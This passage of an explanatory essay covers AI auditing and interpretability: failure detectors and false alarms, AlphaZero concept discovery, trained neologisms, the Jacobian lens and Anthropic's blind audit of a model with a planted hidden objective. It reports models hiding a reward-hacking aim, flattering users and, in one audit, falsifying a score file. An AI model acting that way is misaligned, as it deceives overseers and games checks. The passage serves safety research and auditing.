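Suppose a developer has a much better detector, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, giving it an AUROC of roughly 0.95. The developer runs it on a million inputs, ten of which produce failures. It catches nine of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless inputs, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is real. At five minutes per flag, one person would need more than 100 working days to review them all, and might well dismiss a real failure after hundreds of false alarms.

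The next table shows what some changes would do to the queue.

| Change | Flags to review | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 10,000 | 9 |
| False alarms cut to 0.1%, with detection unchanged | About 1,000 | 9 |
| A second, independent detector with the original error rates checks every flag | About 108 | 8 |
| The detector watches only the 10,000 riskiest actions, which include all ten failures | About 109 | 9 |

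Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually makes the detector miss more failures. Adding a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, detectors that used activations and detectors that used sparse autoencoder features succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.99. Checking one with the other would probably let most false alarms through.

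Keenan and colleagues suggest using their method as a second stage, after a detector that uses less compute. Their method takes about 12 seconds per input on a model with two billion parameters, so checking a million inputs would take 139 days on one high-end graphics processor, but checking only 10,000 inputs flagged by the first detector would take 33 hours. They have not yet measured how much their method's mistakes differ from those of the detectors that use less compute.

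A developer who monitors only risky actions must decide which actions are risky, such as those that move money or change access permissions. This requires some idea of what a failure could damage, but not of how the failure would happen.

A reviewer could also sort the flags into groups and read a few from each, much as Hodoscope's users sample clusters of agents' actions, because ten thousand false alarms probably have far fewer causes. When Keenan and colleagues planted two triggers in one language model, the inputs with each trigger formed their own cluster, separate from the normal inputs. But a failure that happens only once could end up in a large group of harmless oddities, where a small sample would probably miss it.

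Some uses don't require anyone to read the queue. The vault's owner can choose a plan that the detector hasn't flagged. A chatbot's operator could pass flagged requests to an older model with a good record, and about one user in a hundred would get a slightly worse answer. These uses may prevent harm, but nobody learns what the failures were.

### Most unusual activity is harmless

The false-alarm calculation assumes that new inputs resemble the trusted ones. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by translating harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of them. If one input in a hundred were in Swahili, the queue in the example would nearly double.

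Once someone has checked that an oddity is harmless, developers can add examples of it to the trusted data so that reviewers don't have to keep dismissing it. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations, the detector flagged only 7.6% of such conversations and caught as many real failures as before. Swahili is an easy case, though, because a language is simple to recognise and a few examples can represent it. The addition might also make the detector miss failures that occur only in Swahili, but the researchers didn't test this.

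Christiano was more concerned that the detector would flag new behavior that is useful. Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, and then the AI invents a trap that stops a thief. The diamond stays on camera for a new reason, so the detector may flag the trap just as it would flag a fake diamond. His tentative solution is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate normally agree because the diamond is there, and that is still the reason when the trap works. If a thief fools both, they agree because he tampered with each of them. A detector that checks why the sensors agree could accept the trap and still flag the theft. But this too depends on the definition of "explanation" that ARC was still looking for.

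### A failure in the trusted data counts as normal

If the model already fails in some of the trusted cases, the detector learns the failure as part of normal behaviour. Christiano addresses this by assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share, ε, of the behaviour in the trusted data. The detector considers every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour, and flags a new case if at least one of those sets does not explain it.

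For example, suppose three reasons account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. Under the assumption, the first two are too common to be bad, but the third could be bad because the other two explain 99.5% of the cases without it. The detector therefore flags every new case that depends on the third reason. This causes more false alarms, since a rare reason may be innocent.

Keenan and colleagues tested their detection method on an image classifier with a planted trigger. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, the AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference. A few overlooked failures in the trusted data would therefore weaken such a detector without making it useless.

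Neither the assumption about ε nor this result helps with a failure that is common in the trusted data. If OpenAI had used ordinary conversations with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o as its trusted data, the detector would have learned that flattery was normal, and might have flagged a candid answer instead.

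## Concepts without human names, from AlphaZero's chess to language models

A detector can flag unusual activity that nobody understands, but somebody must eventually work out what the model was doing. This may be hard if the model relies on a concept for which people have no word. Been Kim of Google DeepMind pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. Most research on the insides of networks looks for concepts in the overlap. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in the machine's circle that lay outside the human one, and tried to teach them to people. PNAS published a version of the study in 2025.

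AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person.

### A plan that a grandmaster missed

In one position from the study, White's pieces look active on the kingside, the half of the board where both kings start. Most players would continue there with Rxh5, a rook capture on h5, and a grandmaster who analysed the position for the study chose that move. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row. The queen can then go to c4 while other pieces regroup towards the opposite side of the board. White cannot break through on the kingside, and according to AlphaZero's calculations this is the only plan that keeps an advantage.

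Any club player can follow the moves once somebody points them out, but people have no name for what this position has in common with others in which AlphaZero would make a similar decision. Schut and colleagues suspect that people who have been attacking on one side are primed to continue there, whereas AlphaZero changes plans more readily. But that is their interpretation of one example, and they needed a way to find such concepts without interpreting each position first.

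### From a choice of moves to a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues assumed that when AlphaZero clearly prefers one sequence to another, a concept explains the preference, and that this concept is a direction in the network's activations.

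To find the direction, they compare the chosen line of play with a worse one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at some layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the worse line. They look for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it leaves most entries at zero. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the worse line at every step. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. T is 5 or 10, and the researchers add further worse lines that branch off later in the sequence. They leave out pairs that AlphaZero rates almost equally, because its choice between those may be arbitrary.

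A vector of zeros meets these conditions as written, so in practice the program must also require some margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the activations have only three numbers. The chosen line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 0, 0.5) after one move and by (1, 0, 0.5) after two. The vector (1, 0, 0) satisfies both conditions and has size 1. Using only the third number would require (0, 0, 2), which has size 2, so the program picks the first vector.

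The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. At the layer they used most, the conditions held on new positions 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for a standard set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, a chess engine with many hand-written rules.

However, that layer has 16,384 numbers and one position supplies only a few comparisons, so many vectors will separate the lines by accident and mean nothing in other positions. Others will represent ideas that every chess player knows.

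### The two filters

The researchers therefore began with positions likely to involve something difficult. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games and kept the 3,974 positions in which the finished program preferred a different move from a slightly weaker version saved earlier in training. The two versions differed in these positions because of something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

Schut and colleagues first filtered the candidate vectors by testing whether a weaker network could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected positions in which the concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's choice. The weaker network, or student, was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero's move preferences on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other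 students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the results they show, students trained on a concept's own positions improved much more on that concept than students trained on random ones.

This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper attributes that figure to the rule for selecting students, so some candidates may have been removed because no saved copy was weak enough on the concept to serve as a student, rather than because the student failed to learn it.

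The second filter was novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and on as many from human games. From each set they derived a list of basic patterns that combine to produce the activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k patterns in each list:

novelty = error using human-game patterns − error using AlphaZero-game patterns

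They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried. This second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty test was not very strict, since nearly three quarters of the teachable concepts passed it. It also measures what appears in human games, which is narrower than what people understand. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky to play against the clock.

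### Four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who have all won world championship titles, were the human students. Each received puzzles at home, four for each of three or four concepts, and had two hours to write down their moves and thoughts. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without anyone explaining the concepts in words, and two more hours on new puzzles that involved the same concepts.

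An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the written reasoning was sound. Schut and colleagues report percentages without identifying the players, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
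| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though one by only a single puzzle. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen.

The study had no control group for the grandmasters. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and after an hour with AlphaZero's analyses the players may have learned to guess the kind of move it tends to play without learning the concepts. When the students were neural networks, the study compared them with networks trained on random positions. Similarly, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions and then taken the same final test, but there are few players of this strength to recruit.

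The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one opening, a grandmaster made the natural bishop move to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which tempts Black to chase it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough that, in one line, a queen sacrifice works a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why the pawn move mattered. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first and two of the four afterwards.

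In other comments, players described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural". But one player, who had chosen a flashy sacrifice over AlphaZero's quiet pawn move, decided that the quiet move was strong and still within the human perspective. Players also sometimes failed to learn a concept. One found AlphaZero's move for a concept about gaining space by giving up a pawn, but missed it in the final round. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

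### What chess supplied

The study depended on having correct answers to compare moves against. AlphaZero's strength was a good reason to believe that Qc1 was better than Rxh5 before anyone knew why. The researchers also had AlphaZero play positions out against itself and kept those where the results matched its estimate. They could then grade a grandmaster's move without first agreeing on how to describe the concept.

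Even this key depends on an assumption about what counts as good. In one drawn position, AlphaZero pushes a pawn to g4 and forces the draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also draw but give a human opponent chances to make a mistake, and called g4 "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero evaluates moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so all drawing moves are equally good by its measure. The disagreement is small, because wins, draws and losses are the final measure for both.

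A safety reviewer who finds an unexplained feature in a language model could use part of this procedure. The reviewer could study twenty passages in which the feature is active and twenty in which it is not, then sort twenty new passages the same way. Eighteen correct answers would be good evidence that the reviewer had learned the concept, even if the reviewer could not put it into words. But the task has no outcome comparable to winning a chess game, so the score would not show whether the feature was dangerous. A full list of the model's features would not show which ones were dangerous either.

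The rewards used in training are a poor substitute for the result of a game. If researchers had applied the method to the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and looked for a direction that separated highly rewarded answers from less rewarded ones, they might well have found flattery and mistaken it for something that made answers better.

The first filter is also wrong for this purpose. A concept that no student can learn may still influence what the program does, though it makes sense to leave it out of a chess lesson. A safety team that kept only the teachable concepts would have a set that people can understand, but wouldn't know how much behaviour depended on the rest. It could at least keep the rejected directions and watch when they become active, which doesn't require anyone to understand them. Neither set would include concepts that don't correspond to a single direction, because the optimisation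 looks only for single directions.

### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from examples and already shared a rich vocabulary for chess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words to discuss what language models have learned. A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations, but not so much that it applies to everything. People can also combine it with other words, so someone who knows "house" and "boat" can make sense of "houseboat".

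They also hope that new words will make researchers less likely to see what they expect. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. That name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A label such as "machine sentiment" would remind people that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

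One objection is that existing words are enough if people use more of them. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may be possible for any concept, but reply that conversation would be hopeless if people had to describe a house each time they mentioned one. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but the concession weakens the claim in the title. A reviewer deciding whether to release a model could make do with an accurate paragraph, though it would be harder to know that the paragraph is accurate.

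They also argue that a complete map of a network would not be enough. Neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but still can't explain its behaviour from the map.

### Training a word

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers tested the idea on Gemma 3, a small open-weight model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., 2025) describes how to add a word to a model without changing anything else in it.

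A language model uses a table to convert each input token into a vector called an embedding. The researchers add a row to this table for the new word, starting with the embedding of an ordinary word largely unrelated to the intended meaning. They add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, to 700 everyday questions. For each question, they supply answers that have the chosen quality and answers in the model's usual style. Training adjusts only the new embedding, to make the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely. If a user leaves the word out, the model behaves exactly as before.

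The team trained words for seven qualities, including shortness, flattery and wrongness. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers the word closed:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

A value of 0% means no effect, and 100% means the answers match the training examples on that measure. The seven words averaged 92%.

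The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant. The training examples contain no definitions, so the model had to describe something it had learned only as a behavior. For the word trained on wrong answers, it wrote that such answers show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A model can also invent a plausible definition. To check for this, the researchers replaced the new word with the description and measured whether it changed the answers in the same way as the word had, a test they call plug-in evaluation. They tried both single synonyms and longer descriptions. To produce the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions about the word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction.

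| Quality trained into the word | The word itself | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The word trained on frequent use of "like" shows the risk of relying on a model's account of itself. Gemma picked up the habit completely, but its description of the habit closed less than a third of the gap. Even that may overstate how well Gemma could explain it, because the researchers suspect Gemini noticed how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies.

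A high score can also mislead. The long description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of random characters. This made the model's answers even more wrong than the training examples, but it poorly describes the habit of answering a question incorrectly. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description moves one chosen measure, and two quite different behaviours can move that measure by the same amount.

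### The strange case of "lack"

The researchers had found the reason for such tests by accident, in an informal experiment. They trained a word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms for it. The list included "absence" and "no", which seemed odd but possible, and "lack", which seemed less related.

Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That closes about 65% of the gap to the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. Asked for a lack answer about how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat". The word "lack" also shortened the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

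Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, meaning words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on a model. A person told that "lack" means brevity can probably see a connection, since a short answer lacks something, but few people would have predicted it. Both models come from Google, so models from other companies may react differently.

Some of the other synonyms probably reflect the method more than the concept. The embeddings for flattery, refusal, wrong answers and the use of "like" all started from the word "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and those for the wrong-answer word included "small" and "tiny". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Training evidently changed what these embeddings did without fully removing their original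 meaning. If a reviewer asked the model about them, its answers would partly reflect the words the researchers started from.

Machine-only synonyms also make it harder to check a description by reading it. A reviewer who sees "lack" in a list of synonyms may discard it as noise, although it works better than many words that look more sensible. Conversely, "record" looks reasonable next to "statement" on the list for single-sentence answers, but it had no effect.

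### Naming a concept is different from finding one

In nearly all these experiments, people decided what the word should mean and supplied examples of it. The method names a set of examples that people have already collected, so it does not find failures that nobody knew about.

Two of the experiments come closer. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them. They trained a new word for "good" on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, so the model's scores determined the word's meaning. The model gave a detailed recipe when asked for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, but refused and warned about hazardous ingredients when asked for one that was extremely not "good". It apparently treated refusing as the worst kind of answer. Still, the two kinds of request led to average scores of only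 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and anyone who read the lowest-scoring answers would have seen the refusals without a new word.

In the other experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer according to a Gemini model. People can measure this quality with a formula, but they have no everyday name for it and can't easily describe it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead.

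This suggests a way to combine naming with searching. If comparing two models turned up a feature that nobody could explain, researchers could collect the passages that activate it most, use them as training examples for a new word, and ask the model about that word. Models can pass traits to related models through data that looks meaningless to people, such as strings of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues similarly propose that training a word on such data might help researchers study what it carries. Researchers would still need to check the model's answer with a plug-in test, which requires a measure of the behaviour in question.

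### Familiar labels for unfamiliar features

Researchers can't study millions of features one by one, the way the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines, so they usually have a language model write the labels. A program collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and the model describes what they have in common. Some researchers then check the label by having a model use it to predict the feature's activity on new text.

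The labelling model describes features in ordinary phrases because that is what it has learned to write. Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages, of which 90 come from contracts. The other ten come from a medical form, a software licence and other documents whose claims the reader can't easily check. The labelling model will probably write "legal contracts", and that label will predict the feature well. If the feature really responds to claims the reader can't check, a safety reviewer would want to know, but the label would give them no reason to look again, and the ten exceptions would count as errors.

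The chess study shows that a familiar phrase can leave out part of a concept. To describe AlphaZero's concepts, Schut and colleagues calculated which human-labelled concepts tended to appear in the same positions. The concept behind the bishop move to g5 had strong links to "space" and "recapture". They describe another as related to control of the centre and to active pieces. Grandmasters know these ideas well, but one still missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for the second concept. After studying examples, the player solved two more of the four puzzles. The phrase "control of the centre" alone would probably not have taught grandmasters anything.

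Reviewers can partly protect themselves by reading a feature's strongest examples along with passages where it is only moderately active and passages where its label fails. This takes longer than reading the label.

### Reading activations as words

Other methods translate a model's activations directly into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced one such method, the Jacobian lens, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

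The lens estimates how activations at one layer tend to affect the model's token scores, both for the next token and for later ones. To do so, it calculates how much the final layer's activation vector would change if the earlier one changed slightly, and averages the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. The reading for an activation vector h is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

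where norm rescales the vector, W is the table that the model normally uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A researcher reads the tokens at the top of the list.

Because of the averaging, the list can include words that the model might say in another context but is not about to say now. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "ERROR" appeared when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned. Swapping the patterns for these words confirmed that some of them affect the model's answers. The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but it answered 6 after the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant".

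The readings can also contain unexpected words. The researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out a sentence. The forbidden subject nearly always appeared in the readings, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93%. In the version of the model without post-training, "damn" appeared in 30% of trials and the "fail" words in 17%. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the model was told to think about the subject. No checklist would have included "damn", so examining the readings without a checklist can reveal something that nobody had specified.

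The meaning of "damn" here is less certain. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but they haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear. The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 raised a similar question. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance but falsified the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers, and the meaning of that word is clear enough. "Realistic" appeared as it decided to make the edit, and Anthropic thinks this probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. A reviewer who didn't know what the model did next could easily have found "realistic" reassuring.

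The lens scores every token in the vocabulary, so it always returns a ranked list, whatever the activations contain. If the model uses a concept that no token expresses, the lens still returns the nearest tokens and doesn't mark them as a bad fit. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that many important concepts need more than one token. They have extended the method to some longer words and phrases, but these are still limited to existing words.

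### The part that words leave out

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a model's activity such words account for. They tried to rebuild activations from a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. These reconstructions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

They then looked at individual concepts by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" each one and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Lens directions could rebuild a median of only 6 to 7% of the resulting vector's variance, so the rebuilt part was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

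This small part controls what the model reports. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. When they swapped only the part that words could express, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. That fell to 5% when they swapped only the other part, scaled to the same strength.

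The rest still contributes to the model's output, though. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, although no word for "adjective" appeared in the readings. That word appeared only when the model was asked what part of speech would come next.

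A model can therefore use information that doesn't show up in the lens readings. When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. So the lens should be better at exposing a plan that the model reasons through than a habit that training has made automatic. Flattery could be either, because a model might work out that praise will please the user, or it might write praise automatically, as it does when continuing a passage in Spanish.

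The tests on misaligned models mostly used words the researchers had chosen in advance. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. On ordinary coding requests, its readings at the start of an answer included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while an unmodified model's readings did not. The researchers measured this difference over 40 prompts by counting words from a fixed list related to deception. Such a count works well for comparing models, but it would miss a model whose bad behaviour came with words like "helpful" or "realistic".

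To look for what a feature's label has missed, researchers could take the feature's direction, remove the part that the label or nearest words explain, and add only the remainder to the model's activations. If the model's answers still changed, the label would be incomplete, and researchers could read the changed answers for clues to what it missed. They would have to test a wide range of prompts, since a remainder that affects only medical advice would not change a recipe. They would also have to notice the change, but they could do so without having a word for its cause.

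## A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

A blind audit tests how well people can find a flaw in a model when they haven't been told what it is. The people who built the model know the flaw, so they can grade the answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a model to have a secret aim, then gave it to four other teams, who knew that something was wrong with the model but not what.

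### Fifty-two invented errors

Developers often train chatbots with scores from a reward model, a second network that has learned to imitate human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot could exploit if it knew about them. The builders made up 52 such mistakes. According to one, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when the chocolate ruins the dish. Others concerned subjects such as variable names in Python code and whether health advice should send people to a doctor.

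The builders first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the errors as real discoveries. The model learned about the errors but didn't yet exploit them. The builders then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52 errors, and it began to do so, for example by putting chocolate in sushi. Its answers still readily gave high scores as its goal, which would have made the audit too easy. So the builders also trained it to hide its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

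Anthropic held back five errors to test whether the model had learned 47 separate habits or one general aim. The model also exploited those five, along with new errors first described to it during testing. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

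Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher who took part in the audit, described the objective a little differently on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his account, the model believed that AI models behave in these ways, and it behaved that way itself because it was an AI model. For example, after reading an invented report that AIs love giving financial advice, it might give some when asked about volcanoes, even though the report didn't mention reward models.

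Other evidence favours Anthropic's description. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test in which the model read about a new preference, attributed either to a reward model or to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. During training, the model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences grew by 11 percentage points. Both descriptions may be partly right, but an auditor who gave only Bricken's might have lost the game, because the graders wanted an answer about errors in reward models.

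### The rules

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts through an API. Bricken recalls that the teams had three days.

The teams first investigated however they liked. The organisers then gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and list any other bad behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to explain that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models, and identify the 52 errors.

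### From chocolate to the documents

All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified its hidden objective. Each team's breakthrough was finding the invented documents, which made up a very small part of the training data.

The model's answers contained many clues to its hidden objective. People who chatted with it soon noticed odd habits, and when they asked about the chocolate in the sushi, it replied vaguely that chocolate added depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Auditors also began an answer for it, written as private notes that stopped after "I should remember not to mention", and the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models.

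The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features they activated. One feature was most active on training passages about errors in reward models, which led the researcher straight to the documents. Descriptions of the model's odd habits activated features that were active on the same passages, so features could also link the habits to the documents.

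A team that had the documents could compile the list by reading them. The team could also ask the model for everything it knew about errors in reward models. The builders had trained the model to hide why it behaved as it did, but it would still list the errors.

The fourth team failed despite extensive efforts. Anthropic attributes this to the team's lack of access to the training data, which is plausible given how the other teams succeeded. But the fourth team also had no access to the model's weights, so it couldn't use a sparse autoencoder, and we can't tell from the game which limitation mattered more. Skill may also have played a part. One commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, doubted that the team was as good as professional jailbreakers, though this commenter had applied to join it and been turned down.

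### What each technique contributed

After the game, Anthropic's researchers studied eight auditing techniques on the same model. They already knew its hidden objective and would recognise evidence of it, so this was an easier test than the game.

They first checked the 90-minute win, in which the sparse autoencoder had seemed to extract hidden knowledge from the model. They used the researcher's prompt as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The search found the invented documents just as well as the autoencoder had, because the prompt and the documents were both about AI models behaving in unintended ways. The team could therefore have won without examining the model.

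Search worked because the training data contained a written explanation of the flaw. Anthropic warns that auditors can't expect this with a real model. For instance, the insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly malicious contained no discussion of malicious AI, so the same query would probably have found nothing useful. A flaw that comes from the rewards used in training may leave auditors even less text to search.

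The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom. Searching the training data with the text of a chocolate omelette recipe returns more recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes that recipe represent errors in reward models. The researchers turned these features on and off and confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is the study's best evidence that looking inside a model can add something to searching its data. Still, Anthropic says its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

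The autoencoder had an advantage, too, because its training had included the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a ready-made autoencoder on their replication, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the same documents. Among the 20 features most active when the assistant begins its reply, they found one that responds to the invented documents and also whenever the model exploits an error, whether by adding pointless decimals or by urging the user to vote.

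In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor would learn very little from its usual label. The auditor might still wonder why a chemistry feature was active during a reminder to vote. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game, and they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

Chatting with the model exposed odd behavior but did little to explain it. Some unusual prompts revealed more. A chatbot normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation, and the builders had trained the model to hide its objective in that role. If a tester makes it write the user's next message as well, it sometimes writes a question that reveals the objective. Samuel Marks, one of the study's lead authors, told VentureBeat that this simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans".

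It didn't happen often. A related method, which asks the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant, worked much better. The table gives the rates for the original model. The last column assumes the attempts are independent.

| What the model has to write | Texts that reveal something about the errors | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The user's next message | 1.2% | About 250 |
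| Anything at all, from an empty prompt | 2.4% | About 125 |
| The rest of a third-person description of the assistant | 11.4% | About 25 |

The fourth team might have got further with these methods, none of which requires the weights, if its interface allowed text outside the usual chat format. Someone would still have had to notice the remark about reward models and see that it mattered.

The leaks may also come from how the builders planted the flaw. In the LessWrong discussion, the researchers pointed out that the model had read many plain statements about AI models exploiting these errors, so it could repeat them to explain its own behaviour. They expected the leaks from an empty prompt to disappear almost entirely if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training text. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained their Llama model harder to conceal its objective, using conversations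 in which Claude tried to make it confess. Afterwards, the user's message and the third-person description almost never revealed the objective, although the training hadn't used either method.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that data search and interpretability were also the most useful tools for the automated agents that later repeated the audit. But Kocher and colleagues got clues without either tool by comparing token scores on a similar Llama model.

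### How open-ended was the search?

Nobody gave the winning teams a list of threats. The sentence that led to the 90-minute win mentions "concerning behaviors" without naming any, and no ordinary safety checklist would include a check for chocolate in sushi. So the game is good evidence that people can find a flaw without a check designed for it. But the flaw was a form of reward hacking, a known kind of failure, so the auditors had a familiar explanation available as soon as they saw the words "reward model".

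The teams also had help that auditors of an ordinary model wouldn't have. They knew that there was a flaw, so they had reason to follow up a strange recipe, and to keep looking if they had found nothing by the second day. In a routine review before release, someone would probably have dismissed the chocolate as a silly mistake. The teams could also expect the flaw to have a definite cause in the training, because it was planted. The organisers then gave them a genuine symptom and asked what else had the same cause, which implied that a single explanation would cover many of the oddities.

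The game therefore tested whether auditors could work out what was wrong. A developer about to release a model first has to find out whether anything is wrong, and may have no reason to keep looking if an audit finds nothing. Marks suggested to VentureBeat that developers could give a new model to the people best at finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would "provide some assurance".

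Auditors might also find a hidden objective that isn't there. Every model has odd habits, and an auditor who expects a hidden objective can probably interpret some of them as evidence of one. Suppose that 20 out of 200 models have a hidden objective, and that auditors detect 15 of these but also wrongly flag 36 of the other 180. Only 15 of the 51 flagged models, or 29%, would have a hidden objective. Anthropic's game couldn't measure how often auditors wrongly flag models, because it didn't include a model without a hidden objective.

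### Games with sound models in them

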